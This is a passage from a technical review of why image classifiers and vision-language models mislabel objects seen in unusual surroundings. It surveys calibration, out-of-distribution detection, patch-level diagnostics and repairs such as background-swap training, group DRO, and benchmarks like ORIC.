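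Engineers choose T using labelled images kept out of training. This assumes, as Guo and colleagues state, that those images come from the same distribution as the ones the classifier will later receive. Unusual photographs violate this assumption. Accuracy usually falls further than confidence on them, so they would need a higher T than ordinary photographs.

If a network is underconfident on ordinary images, temperature scaling can worsen its calibration on unusual ones. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found this with ConvNeXt in *Beyond Overconfidence*. The network was right on 86.2% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, but its confidence was too low, giving it an ECE of 9.4 points. Temperature scaling cut the ECE to 1.6 points on those photographs but made calibration worse on ImageNet-A, the natural adversarial examples. Confidence tends to rise relative to accuracy on unusual images, and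 ConvNeXt's original underconfidence had offset some of that rise. Temperature scaling removed this offset by raising the network's confidence to suit ordinary photographs.

Temperature scaling still helped an older vision transformer and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A, though less than on milder changes. Without this correction, the older networks became much more overconfident there, while the ECE of ConvNeXt and two other newer networks changed little. The ResNet-50 result is partly due to how ImageNet-A was made. It contains only photographs that this type of network got wrong, so almost any confidence a ResNet-50 has in its answers is too much.

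Larger changes in appearance can produce very large gaps between confidence and accuracy. *Expectation Consistency Loss* reports expected calibration errors above 55 points for uncorrected ImageNet classifiers tested on sketches. A correction designed for such changes often brought the errors below 15 points. However, sketches alter the object itself, and none of these studies measured calibration separately for objects in unusual surroundings.

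Researchers disagree about why some networks stay better calibrated. Minderer and colleagues compared networks of the same design, first trained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images. After temperature scaling, the smaller version's ECE on ordinary photographs was 1.85, 1.82 and 1.85 points, so more data made almost no difference. They suspected that the network's design mattered more. Hekler and colleagues instead credit training on large collections of similar images, because the newer networks lost their unusual stability when retrained for medical pictures. The findings may be compatible, since Minderer and colleagues' result concerns ordinary images rather than the altered ones in the other study.

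Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks, from recognising animals in camera-trap photographs to reading medical scans. Models that started from large pretrained networks were better calibrated on images from new sources, and an extra test ruled out their size as the reason. Adding unrelated pictures of textures to the images used for fitting T also helped, and about one texture picture for every ten ordinary images worked well. However, this often worsened calibration on ordinary images, as one would expect if they share a single T with images from new sources.

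### Detectors for unfamiliar images

Another approach leaves the probabilities unchanged and rejects images that look unfamiliar. An out-of-distribution detector gives each image a score and rejects the image if the score is below a threshold. The standard baseline, from a 2017 paper by Hendrycks and Gimpel, uses the softmax confidence as the score.

ImageNet-O later provided a hard test for such detectors. It has 2,000 pictures meant to show objects that have no ImageNet label, all chosen because a ResNet-50 gave them an ImageNet label with high confidence. As with ImageNet-A, this selection means that networks similar to the ResNet-50 normally fail.

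The test was also flawed in a simpler way because some of its pictures contained objects that do have an ImageNet label. For *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) looked through 400 random pictures from each of several such collections. They found labelled objects in 20.2% of the pictures from ImageNet-O and 59.5% of those from Places. Sometimes the supposedly new class overlapped with a known one, as "pickle" does with "cucumber", and sometimes a known object was in the background.

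Such pictures lower the scores of better classifiers. One shows a flying fox, which has no ImageNet label, in front of oranges, which do have one. A vision transformer labelled the picture "orange" with high confidence, which counted as a failure to reject it. A ResNet-50 labelled it "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, which counted as a success. In some tests, removing the faulty pictures more than halved the share of images wrongly accepted.

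Bitterwolf and colleagues built a replacement, NINCO, from 5,879 pictures they had checked one by one. Even their best detector accepted 84% of the doughnuts, which the classifier often confused with bagels. The same method accepted every completely black image when combined with ConvNeXt, although plain softmax confidence rejected them all.

Yang and colleagues made a second clean test, ImageNet-OOD, with 31,807 pictures from 637 new classes. Softmax confidence separated these from ordinary ImageNet photographs with an AUROC of 79.8%. The best of eight newer methods reached 80.7%, a lead of 0.9 points, compared with 5.5 points on an older collection. Changes in appearance also misled the newer methods more easily. One detector gave a picture of an ostrich a higher score than 99% of the new-class pictures. After the researchers zoomed in on the ostrich, its score was higher than only 61.6%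 of them, although the classifier still recognised it with 98% confidence.

### Should a detector reject the banana?

A new-class detector should reject only objects that the classifier has no label for, so it should accept a photograph of a banana on a motorbike, whatever the classifier calls it. An error detector should accept the photograph if the classifier answers "banana" and reject it if the answer is "helmet". Yang and colleagues found that none of the newer methods predicted errors better than plain softmax confidence, which had an AUROC of 86.9% on the mixture of ordinary and new-class pictures.

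A perfect new-class detector would therefore not catch the wrong label. A detector that responds to any unusual appearance might reject the photograph, but it would do so whether or not the label was right. In a test that mixed sketches of known objects with photographs of new kinds of object, all nine methods tended to reject the sketches first.

Recent papers still differ on which images a detector should reject. According to *ClusterMine* (2025), an ideal detector would respond to new classes but not to changes of background, camera or style. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses an earlier test that follows this principle, so a detector should accept altered images of known classes. On this test, the paper's own method did about as well as most comparable methods, but an existing method, ASH, did best. By contrast, *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable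 Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) treats blurred or restyled ImageNet pictures as images to reject.

Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that existing detectors miss objects made of familiar parts in an unfamiliar arrangement, such as a cup whose handle and body each resemble parts of a basket. Their new detector checks whether the parts fit together. It suppresses the background by design, so it would probably miss the motorbike. A version that compared objects with their surroundings might detect it, but would also flag the photographs that the classifier gets right.

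### Answering less often

A system that is allowed to abstain has to trade coverage against error, whatever number its detector uses. Coverage is the share of images it answers, and the error rate is the share of those answers that are wrong. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 70 of 100 photographs of bananas on motorbikes. The numbers below are invented.

| Rule | Answered | Right | Wrong | Error rate |
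|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100 | 70 | 30 | 30% |
| Answer at 80% confidence or more | 60 | 48 | 12 | 20% |
| Answer at 95% confidence or more | 30 | 27 | 3 | 10% |
| Reject every unusual photograph | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |

The strictest rule avoids 30 errors but loses 70 right answers. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad an error is compared with an abstention. If an error is as bad as two abstentions, answering everything has the lowest total penalty, at 60 units. If it is as bad as three, the 80% threshold has the lowest, with 12 × 3 + 40 = 76 units against 90 for answering everything. Rejecting all 100 has the lowest penalty of the four rules only when an error is worse than ten abstentions.

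If a wrong answer is c times as bad as abstaining, a well-calibrated system should answer whenever its confidence is above 1 − 1/c, which is 90% for c = 10. This rule fails when the system is overconfident. If answers given at 95% confidence are right only 60% of the time, the system will still answer, even though answering is on average 0.4 × 10 = 4 times as bad as abstaining.

A higher threshold could correct for this only if wrong answers tend to have lower confidence than right ones. The table is based on that assumption. If the motorbike made the classifier more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones, raising the threshold would remove the right answers first.

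Minderer and colleagues compared two networks under this kind of penalty. One had an error rate 8 percentage points lower, while the other had an ECE 0.9 points lower. The more accurate network had the lower total penalty at every error penalty they tried, as long as the system abstained on no more than 70% of images. Better calibration can help a system withhold the label "helmet" when it is likely to be wrong, but a person or another system must then recognise the banana.

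## Where the object is lost inside the network, and what recovers it

How to recover the right label for a banana on a motorbike depends on where the network lost the banana. The banana's pixels may have produced little evidence for "banana", or the rest of the picture may have outweighed that evidence. Researchers can partly tell these cases apart in vision transformers, because these networks keep a separate vector (a list of numbers) for each part of the image until the last step.

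### From patches to one summary vector

A vision transformer cuts an image of H × W pixels into N = HW / P² patches of P × P pixels. ViT-B/16, the network in the main experiment below, takes images of 224 × 224 pixels and uses 16-pixel patches, so it works with a 14 × 14 grid of 196 patches.

The network turns the pixels of each patch into a vector and passes the vectors through 12 blocks of layers. In each block, an operation called self-attention adds a weighted mix of information from the other vectors to each vector. The vector for a patch of banana can therefore pick up information from a wheel on the far side of the picture as early as the first block.

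The last layer calculates label scores from a single vector, so the network has to reduce the 196 vectors to one. Some transformers average them. ViT-B/16 instead adds an extra vector that belongs to no patch and gathers information about the whole image. According to *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (2026), most vision transformers process this summary vector the same way as the patches.

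The summary vector seems to gather much of its information late in the network. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) reports a test in which a simple classifier was used to identify the object from the vectors at each layer of a CLIP model. In the middle layers, the classifier did better with ordinary patch vectors than with the summary vector, and only in the final layers did it do better with the summary vector.

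### Reading a label from every patch

The last layer's weights normally multiply the summary vector, but a researcher can apply them to a patch's vector instead. If uᵢ is the row of weights for label i and xₚ is the vector of patch p, the patch's score for that label is

sᵢ(p) = uᵢ · xₚ

Each patch gets the label with the highest score. This technique, known as the logit lens, works after any block, so it can show how the evidence develops. It is imperfect because training adjusted the classifier's weights to suit the final summary vector, not the patches, so a patch with a low "banana" score may still hold information about the banana in another form.

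A patch labelled "banana" need not contain any banana. Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, looked for the patch whose vector was most similar to the summary vector. That patch lay inside the object's box in only 42.7% of photographs for a vision transformer, compared with 68.4% for a ResNet. Accuracy did not fall when they masked the most similar patches in the input image, even when these covered more than half of it, but it fell sharply when they masked the least similar ones. The patches most like the summary were thus mostly background that had absorbed information about the object.

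### Four outcomes

Bersch and colleagues applied the patch-by-patch readout to 75,000 of their composite images, spread evenly over the range of distances between object and background. They sorted the images by the network's final answer and by how many patches carried the object's exact label after the last block. They also classed a patch as leaning towards the object if its label was clearly closer to the object's label than to the background's, and towards the background if the reverse was true. They then calculated the balance, which is the share of leaning patches that lean towards the object.

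| Outcome | Final answer | Evidence in the patches |
|---|---|---|
| Clean win | Right | At least 20 patches have the object's label, and the balance is above 75% |
| Contested win | Right | Weaker or more mixed |
| Found but lost | Wrong | At least 20 patches have the object's label |
| No detection | Wrong | Fewer than 20 patches have the object's label |

The choice of 20 as the threshold is reasonable, since 98.9% of the correctly classified images reached it. ViT-B/16 classified 57.2% of the composites correctly. Another 14.1% were found but lost, and the remaining 28.7% had no detection. About a third of the errors therefore occurred even though many patches carried the right label.

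In clean wins, the object's label spread from about 2 patches to 142 through the network. The pasted objects cover about a tenth of the picture on average, or some 20 patches, so most of those 142 patches must show background. The label reached only about 54 patches in found-but-lost cases and about 3.5 in cases with no detection.

Found-but-lost errors are near misses. The right label was among the summary vector's top five in 98.7% of them, typically in second place. When the object was not detected, the right label was in the top five in 37% of cases and typically ranked ninth.

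Bersch and colleagues also read a label from the summary vector after each block and measured how close it was to the right label, with an exact match counting as 100%. In found-but-lost cases, closeness rose until the second-to-last block and then fell from about 48% to 23% in the last one, while the patches continued to shift towards the object. Part of this fall occurs because the group includes only images whose final label is wrong, while some of them could still have had the right label one block earlier. The measurement shows that the loss happens in the last block, but not what causes it.

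As the distance between object and background grew, clean wins became rarer, and no-detection cases accounted for most of the drop in accuracy. The share of found-but-lost cases changed much less.

### Swapping the top two labels

If the right label is usually in second place, a rule that recognises such cases could move it to first. Bersch and colleagues based their rule on how the patches supporting each label are arranged. In found-but-lost cases, the runner-up's patches often form a compact cluster, as expected for a real object, while the winner's are scattered. After the second-to-last block, the runner-up had the tighter cluster in about 82% of found-but-lost cases, compared with 33% of clean wins.

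The spread of a label is the average distance of its patches from their common centre, measured in patches. Four patches in a 2 × 2 square have a spread of 0.7. Four at the corners of a square whose sides are 8 patches long have a spread of 5.7. The rule swaps the top two labels if three conditions hold:

- The winner's spread exceeds the runner-up's by more than 1.
- The winner's score leads by less than 1.
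- The distance between the two labels is more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The third condition prevents swaps between similar labels, such as two breeds of dog, which many of the same patches may support.

This rule recovered 4,277 found-but-lost errors, about two in five. It also corrected 428 other errors but turned 456 right answers wrong, for a net gain of 4,249 correct answers on 75,000 images, or 5.7 percentage points. Without the third condition, the rule recovered slightly more errors (4,523) but turned about twice as many right answers wrong (953).

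The second condition means that the top label can be at most 2.7 times as probable as the runner-up. If "helmet" scores 12 and "banana" 9, as in the earlier example of a confident mistake, the rule leaves the wrong label in place. It corrects errors only when the top two scores are close, and a confidence threshold might have caught those errors anyway.

Bersch and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same images they used to measure the gain, so the gain on new images is probably smaller than 5.7 points. Their tests on four other transformers, with the thresholds unchanged, are a better guide.

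| Network | Accuracy before | Found but lost | Share of these recovered | Recovered per right answer broken | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 57.2% | 14.1% | 40.6% | 9.4 | 5.7 points |
| ViT-S/16 (smaller) | 46.3% | 5.7% | 13.8% | 0.7 | 0.9 points |
| ViT-L/16 (larger) | 58.7% | 8.2% | 16.4% | 2.3 | 1.1 points |
| DeiT-B/16 | 52.5% | 8.3% | 23.9% | 2.2 | 1.9 points |
| ViT-RelPos-B/16 | 51.9% | 14.9% | 22.2% | 1.9 | 1.9 points |

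On ViT-S/16, the rule broke more right answers than it fixed found-but-lost errors. It produced a net gain only because it also happened to correct other errors. The last network in the table averages its patches instead of using a summary vector, yet it had the largest share of found-but-lost cases, so the problem can occur without a separate summary vector.

Bersch and colleagues present the rule as a diagnostic test, not a product, and say that it does not establish the cause of these errors. Establishing the cause would require changing the network's internal values and checking whether the label changes, as Wang and Lu did for background cues. The evidence comes only from transformers, so the findings may not apply to convolutional networks such as ResNet.

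A more direct repair changes how the network forms its summary. For each number in the summary vector, Shi and colleagues use only the patches whose values change least when a filter smooths the patch's vector. They expect these patches to belong to the object. In a transformer trained on ImageNet labels, this raised the share of photographs in which the patch most similar to the summary lay inside the object's box from 42.7% to 55.1%. In a smaller comparison, ImageNet accuracy was 64.8% with this method and 64.3% with plain averaging. Their main tests covered finding and outlining objects and did not measure whether the method would correct found-but-lost errors. Limiting the spread of information can also reduce accuracy, which fell from 72.3% to 63.9% when Shi and colleagues restricted self-attention to small windows in every layer of another transformer.

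### Training on swapped backgrounds

If the patches contain almost no evidence of the banana, no rule for combining them can recover it. One remedy is to train the network on objects in many different surroundings. Xiao and colleagues did this with random backgrounds, which made their network more robust but less accurate on unaltered photographs. In *ForAug*, Nauen, Moser and colleagues (2025) avoided that loss for most networks.

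One method starts before training by cutting the labelled object out of each ImageNet photograph and filling the hole with plausible scenery. It uses six existing classifiers to help choose the best cut-out, favouring one that they can recognise and that leaves no sign of the object in the background. During training, it pastes each object onto a random background, at a random position and a varying size. It also mixes in original photographs, using more of them as training goes on.

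ViT-B trained this way reached 81.1% on ordinary ImageNet photographs, up from 77.6%, and gained 16 points on ImageNet-A, a set of natural adversarial examples. The gap between usual and unusual backgrounds on ImageNet-9 narrowed for all the transformers tested, mostly because accuracy on unusual backgrounds rose. But the method also varies the object's size and position, so the backgrounds may not account for all of the gain on ImageNet-A.

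The benefit depends on the network and the rest of its training. ResNet-50 gained 0.5 points on ImageNet. DeiT-S, a small transformer whose standard training already alters the images heavily, did not improve on ImageNet and did slightly worse on several robustness tests. Preparing the cut-outs for ImageNet took just under 30 hours on one multi-GPU machine, about twice as long as training ViT-B once, but the cut-outs can be reused.

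When Nauen and colleagues trained ViT-S, a smaller transformer, on images made by pasting objects onto ordinary photographs, its accuracy fell from 79.1% to about 31%. Those photographs still contained their own objects, so the network was in effect training on pictures like the banana on the motorbike with only one of the two labels. Varying the size of the pasted objects raised accuracy to 43.0%, removing the original objects raised it to 68.7%, and mixing in untouched photographs raised it to 81.2%.

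An earlier method by Shetty and colleagues leaves the object where it is and erases another object in the picture, such as the monitor beside a keyboard. They tested it on UnRel, a collection of real photographs of unusual combinations, found with searches such as "dog rides bike". Mean average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks photographs with an object above those without it, rose from 0.50 to 0.54. On ordinary photographs it barely changed, from 0.60 to 0.61.

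A stricter version also penalised the classifier during training whenever a photograph without the keyboard got a higher "keyboard" score than one that kept it. Such reversals fell from 34% to 25% of cases, but the score on UnRel was only 0.52. The classifier became less sensitive to the erasure of surrounding objects, but its recognition of objects in unusual combinations did not improve as much.

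### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average penalty, so rare combinations have little influence. Suppose 9,900 photographs show bananas in usual places, with an average penalty of 0.1, and 100 show them in unusual places, with an average penalty of 3. The overall average is 0.129. Halving the penalty for the unusual photographs would lower the overall average by only 0.015.

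Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) replaces the average over all photographs with the average of whichever group is currently worst:

L = max(ℓ₁, ℓ₂, …, ℓ_C)

Here ℓ_c is the average penalty in group c, and the full method adds a term that gives small groups more weight. In the example, halving the penalty for the unusual photographs would lower L from 3 to 1.5. Someone has to sort the training photographs into groups before the method can be used.

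Madras and Zemel tested this and similar methods on their natural out-of-context benchmark, NOOCh (2021). It consists of the 12 yes-or-no questions, out of 171, on which unusual context raised a classifier's penalty most. For each question, they sorted the training images into four groups by whether the object was present and whether its strongest context was present, such as cow or no cow, with or without grass. They identified this context by measuring how much more of the picture it covers than the object does, on average, in photographs of the object.

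The table gives the chance, in percent, that a hard photograph with the object gets a higher score than a hard photograph without it. For comparison, it includes Waterbirds, a popular artificial test made by pasting land birds and water birds onto land or water backgrounds. The Waterbirds figure measures how well a network separates the two kinds of bird on mismatched backgrounds.

| Training method | Waterbirds | NOOCh, missing or misleading context objects | NOOCh, unusual scene as a whole |
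|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.1 | 86.5 | 82.6 |
| More weight for rare groups | 74.4 | 90.5 | 84.9 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 78.8 | 89.9 | 84.4 |
| Group DRO | 92.9 | 91.1 | 84.9 |

Invariant risk minimisation favours features for which the same final classifier works best in every group. Group DRO gained nearly 24 points on Waterbirds but only 4.6 and 2.3 points on real photographs, where giving rare groups more weight did about as well. The four groups in Waterbirds describe exactly what changes in the test, but a real scene can be unusual in many ways that a grouping such as "with or without grass" does not capture.

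Two pictures from the benchmark show where group DRO helps and where it hurts. For cows standing on pavement, ordinary training gave "cow" a probability of about 0.6%, and group DRO gave it about 50%. For white cows in a field behind a giraffe, where the grass was helpful evidence, group DRO lowered the probability from about 74% to 25%. Madras and Zemel found that, on average, methods that did better on hard photographs tended to do worse on easy ones. The methods that used context groups also did not improve calibration, even on the hard photographs.

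Later results for group DRO are no more encouraging. Janouskova and colleagues compare published methods on Spawrious, a set of artificial pictures in which each dog breed has its own background during training and a different one in the test. Group DRO scored 80.6%, while two versions of ordinary training scored 77.5% and 80.9%. The best of the other training methods reached 90.2%. A network trained and tested on crops of the dog reached 96.4% without background labels.

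### Locating the object first

Because cropping can also remove helpful context, Janouskova and colleagues keep both the crop and the whole picture, and choose between their answers. A detector that does not need to know the labels proposes boxes and gives each an "objectness" score, w, for how likely it is to contain a complete object. The classifier labels each crop with a confidence p. The method takes the crop with the highest product w × p and uses its label if

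w × p > w₁ × p_full

where w₁ is the highest objectness score in the picture and p_full is the confidence for the whole image. Otherwise, it keeps the whole image's label.

Suppose a banana lies on a garage floor, and the classifier labels the whole picture "helmet" with 70% confidence. The detector gives the banana the highest objectness score, 0.6, and the classifier labels its crop "banana" with 90% confidence. The method chooses the crop because its product is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, while the whole picture's is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. Now suppose the banana lies on a motorbike with an objectness score of 0.8, and the classifier labels the motorbike's crop "motorcycle" with 95% confidence. The method would then choose the motorbike's crop over the banana's, because the motorbike's product is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76.

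With this rule, ConvNeXt's accuracy rose from 82.4% to 83.4% on ordinary ImageNet photographs and from 10.4% to 25.6% on ImageNet-A. SigLIP2's accuracy on the same two sets rose from 82.1% to 82.4% and from 60.9% to 65.9%, whereas crops alone had lowered its accuracy on ordinary photographs. Some of the improvement may come from having two predictions to choose from, which often helps even if neither concerns context.

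The method needs no retraining, but it has to run a detector and then classify several crops as well as the whole picture. It also depends on the detector drawing accurate boxes. On Hard ImageNet, whose objects appear in strongly typical surroundings, SigLIP2 lost 1.3 points because the boxes were often wrong. When the researchers gave the detector the right label, the method improved SigLIP2's score instead. Poor boxes also kept the method from improving very large classifiers trained on labelled images.

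### Separate streams for object and context

Bomatter and colleagues built the choice between object and context into the network itself. One stream of their two-stream network processes an enlarged crop of the object, and the other processes the whole scene. The network makes one prediction from the object alone and another from both streams. It also estimates how far to trust the object, as a number t between 0 and 1, and combines the predictions:

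P(label) = t × P_object(label) + (1 − t) × P_both(label)

If the object alone gives "banana" 95% and the object combined with a motorbike scene gives it 20%, weighting the first score by t = 0.9 and the second by 1 − t yields 87.5%. With t = 0.3, the result is 42.5%, and another label may win.

In practice, the network did not ignore misleading scenes often enough. For the largest objects in the pasting experiment, it scored 83.0% with the object's box alone but 66.4% in a clashing scene. DenseNet, which received only the crop, scored nearly as high in clashing scenes, at 63.5%. The second stream helped more in the original photographs, where the network scored 92.9% and DenseNet 74.9%. Bomatter and colleagues trained the network on everyday photographs, in which the scene usually helps, so it probably had little chance to learn when to ignore the scene. They also supplied the object's box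 in every test, but a classifier in real use would have to find the object first.

### Which repair suits which banana

These methods act at different points in the network, so the right choice depends on which failure caused the classifier to mislabel the banana. No experiment measured gains separately for each of these failures, so the pairings of method and failure below are inferences from how each method works.

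| What goes wrong | Repair most likely to help | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Many patches support "banana", but "helmet" narrowly wins | Re-ranking the top two labels | It cannot correct confident errors and needs access to the network's internal values |
| The banana is too small to leave much evidence | Locating and enlarging it | The detector may favour the motorbike |
| The network relies on kitchens to recognise bananas | Training on swapped backgrounds | Someone must prepare the cut-outs and retrain the network |
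| The training set has a few bananas on motorbikes, but they barely affect the average penalty | Group DRO, or more weight for rare groups | Someone must label the groups, and a group with no photographs cannot help |
| The banana is half hidden in a kitchen, and a crop alone is ambiguous | Combining object and context | The same reliance on context can mislead when the banana is on a motorbike |
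| The answer is "motorcycle", and a motorbike is in the picture | Scoring each label separately | The network needs training with several labels per photograph |

In its errors on the composites, ViT-B/16 failed to detect the object twice as often as it detected the object and then lost it. Enlarging the object could therefore correct more errors than re-ranking if the detector finds it, and so could changing the training data if the new images resemble the photographs the classifier will receive.

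## The same failure in models that answer in words

The vision-language models behind today's chatbots answer in words rather than choosing one label from a fixed list. A user can ask about each object in a photograph of a banana on a motorbike, so naming the motorbike no longer rules out naming the banana. But these models can still be misled by an object's surroundings and by what they have learned from text.

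### Expectations learned from text

Many of these models combine an image encoder with a language model. The encoder, often a vision transformer, turns each patch of the picture into a vector, and a connecting layer converts these vectors into the form in which the language model receives words. The language model processes them together with the question and produces the answer piece by piece, using softmax to calculate a probability for every possible next piece.

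*Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the language model often trains on text alone before its developers connect it to the image encoder. It can learn from text that chickens have two legs, so "two" is a probable answer to "How many legs does this chicken have?" before the model uses the picture. This expectation acts as a third factor in the earlier formula, which multiplied evidence from the object by evidence from the scene. If the pixels favour three legs by 20 to 1 but the expectation from text favours two by 1,000 to 1, the combined odds are 50 to 1 for "two".

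Models can answer many questions from the text alone, even when the questions seem to require a picture. *Ill-Posed by Design* (Meivar, Perek and colleagues, June 2026) describes a test with 331 questions about the sizes of objects in photographs of kitchens, desks and other everyday places. An answer counted as right if it was within 10% of the tape measurement. ChatGPT 5.5 got 36.9% right without the photographs. With the photographs, the best of 12 models with downloadable weights got 30.8% right, and a person got 39.3%.

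The downloadable models did use the pictures. In one experiment, Meivar and colleagues hid everything except the object in question, then replaced it with a different object from the same photograph. The swap lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-235B, one of the two best downloadable models, by 20.3 percentage points. The model may have used the picture mainly to recognise the object and then given a typical size for its kind.

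The scene also affects these models, but it can help or hurt. In *Contextual Inference from Single Objects in Vision-Language Models* (March 2026), Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig asked two models to pick the name of an object from eight options. InternVL3.5 was right 91% of the time with the whole photograph and 76% when grey replaced everything but the object. LLaVA 1.5, an older model, improved from 62% to 71% with the grey background. The wrong options were typical of other kinds of scene, so the scene strongly hinted at the right answer. For LLaVA, the rest of the photograph apparently distracted more than it helped.

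### A missed train and an imaginary ball

A misleading scene can make a model miss an object that is present or report one that is absent. *ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) shows both errors in the August 2025 version of GPT-5. Asked about a picture of an office, the model reported a computer mouse but denied that there was a train, although one was prominently in view. Asked about a baseball field, it correctly denied that there was a car but reported a sports ball that was not there. In Madras and Zemel's terms for classifiers, the train is a hard positive and the ball is a hard negative.

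Li and colleagues attribute both errors to weak evidence from the part of the picture that shows the object, which leaves the model relying on the scene. They also cite a theory that training encourages such guesses because right-or-wrong scoring gives no credit for "I don't know".

They first tried this out on 50 questions from POPE, an earlier test that asks whether a given object is in a picture. They kept each picture and its correct answer, but changed the object. For a baseball field, "Is there a baseball bat in the image?" became "Is there a vehicle in the image?", and the answer was still yes. For a rural scene with a cow, "truck" became "sheep", and the answer was still no. Four models that had scored between 96 and 100 on the original questions scored about 60 on the new ones. GPT-5 fell from 100 to 61. (The scores are averages of the F1 measure for "yes" and "no" questions, which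 here nearly equals the percentage of right answers, so guessing gives about 50.)

Visual difficulty could partly explain the fall. The researchers rule it out because the pictures are identical, but the questions ask about different objects. A vehicle beside a baseball field may be small or half hidden, and "vehicle" is a vaguer word than "baseball bat", so it may be less clear what counts. Sheep also look more like cows than trucks do. The original 50 questions were unusually easy too, since the same four models score only 87 to 89 on POPE as a whole. With so few questions, chance alone could move a score of 60 by about 14 points either way.

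The full test, ORIC-Bench, has 2,000 questions about 1,000 COCO photographs, and half of the correct answers are "yes". To build a "yes" question, a program ranks the objects in a photograph by area. It gives GPT-5 the names of the larger half, without the picture, and asks whether one of the smaller objects is likely to be there too. If GPT-5 answers "no", the object can be used in the question. In the paper's illustration, this step selects an apple, a banana and an orange.

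For a "no" question, the program finds another photograph that is most similar to the original and uses CLIP to score how well the name of each absent object fits that second photograph. It then asks about the highest-scoring objects, such as an oven or a microwave. The table gives results for three question-answering models and for Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro, a detector that searches a picture for objects named in text.

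| Model | Score on POPE | Score on ORIC | Present objects missed (ORIC) | Absent objects reported (ORIC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 88.6 | 78.6 | 29% | 11% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (2025) | 88.0 | 79.6 | 25% | 15% |
| InternVL3-9B (2025) | 88.7 | 76.9 | 28% | 18% |
| Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro (2024) | 85.0 | 72.5 | 8% | 45% |

On the full test, the best models score about 10 points lower than on POPE, not 40. The question-answering models in the table more often make the error with the train, while the detector mostly makes the one with the ball. GPT-5's score may be slightly too low compared with the others, because the "yes" questions are ones where its own predictions from text were wrong.

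### How much of the fall comes from small objects

The full test largely avoids the problem of loose words by using COCO's own object names, such as "truck". Object size is still a problem, because every "yes" object is among the smaller half of the objects in its photograph. In ORIC, 45% of the "yes" questions are about small objects and 14% are about large ones, compared with 28% and 37% in POPE. The table shows how many of the objects GPT-5 found.

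| Size of object | Found in POPE | Found in ORIC |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 78.2% | 67.9% |
| Medium | 88.5% | 71.7% |
| Large | 94.3% | 84.3% |

GPT-5 did worse on ORIC at every object size, so the mix of sizes can't be the whole explanation. Based on the table, GPT-5 would have found about 85% of POPE's objects instead of 88% if POPE had ORIC's mix. It found about 72% in ORIC, so size accounts for roughly 3 points of the 16-point gap. The same calculation for Qwen3-VL-8B gives 3 of 14. The true share may be larger, since ORIC's objects could also be smaller within each size class or more often hidden.

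The "no" questions provide cleaner evidence, because an object's size can't affect the result when the object is absent. GPT-5 correctly rejected 96.1% of absent objects chosen at random but only 84.5% of those chosen to suit the scene. Some of the difference may come from look-alikes, as with the sheep and the cow. The researchers checked 300 questions by hand and found problems with only six, so wrong labels explain little of it.

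Li and colleagues also conclude that the scene as a whole misleads models more than individual companion objects do. They sorted errors that the three best models made under all four wordings of a question, and about half involved the whole scene. But about half of the 300 questions they had checked by hand also involved the whole scene, so these questions may be no harder than the others.

### Five-legged pumas

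ORIC mainly tests how the rest of the picture influences a model's answers. To test the influence of what models have learned about the object itself, Vo and colleagues altered familiar subjects. They used an image generator to add a leg to 91 kinds of animal, including a puma and a chicken, and kept only pictures in which the extra leg was clear. They also added a stripe to the Adidas logo, removed pieces from chessboards and changed flags, game boards, optical illusions and grids of patterns. The questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?", gave no hint of the change.

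The researchers tested five models from the first half of 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five correctly answered every question about a sample of unaltered subjects. On the altered ones, their accuracy averaged 17.1% across the seven kinds of subject and 2.1% on animals. About 76% of all their answers were the usual ones, such as four legs for the puma. The 17.1% average includes yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, on which guessing would score 50%. Without these, it would be about 11%.

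GPT-5, released later in 2025, averaged 30.7% accuracy. It counted chess pieces correctly 84.7% of the time but animal legs only 4.8% of the time. People who saw an altered animal for 0.2 seconds gave the right number of legs 50% of the time, and this rose to 94% for those who had two seconds, so the extra legs were easy enough to see.

A model that counts badly would also fail this test, but other results suggest that expectations cause some of the errors. Writing the subject's name above the picture ("Adidas", for instance) lowered average accuracy by 4.5 points, although the stripes were as visible as before. Removing the background raised average accuracy from 17% to 38%, and the share of usual answers fell from 76% to 35%. But the crop sometimes removed more than the background. For animals, it apparently kept the legs but left out much of the body, which would have helped to identify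 the puma.

Vo and colleagues also looked for where a small model, LLaVA-OneVision, lost the information about the extra leg. A simple classifier they trained on the output of its image encoder distinguished four-legged from five-legged mammals 95.3% of the time. The complete model scored 49.7%, no better than guessing, because it almost always answered "four". The encoder's output therefore contained information about the extra leg that the model's answers did not reflect, much as ViT-B/16 mislabeled objects even when many of its patches carried the correct label.

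The comparison may exaggerate how much the language model discards. The simple classifier had trained on thousands of such pictures and could have learned to detect traces of the editing. The full model also scored only 65.5% at telling four plain rectangles from five, so it counted poorly even when the objects had no usual number.

### Rare but real scenes

A five-legged puma is so improbable that a person might doubt the picture too. *Seeing is Believing* (Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, October 2026) criticises tests with impossible pictures for failing to separate reliance on expectations from reasoning about the impossible. The paper introduces ViSiP-Bench, a set of 4,500 multiple-choice questions about scenes that are rare but real, such as a square watermelon or a boy who cracks a walnut with a smartphone. Some pictures are photographs from the web and others come from image generators.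 Most questions are about the properties, customs or uses of things, not which object is present, so the test is only loosely related to the "banana on a motorbike" problem.

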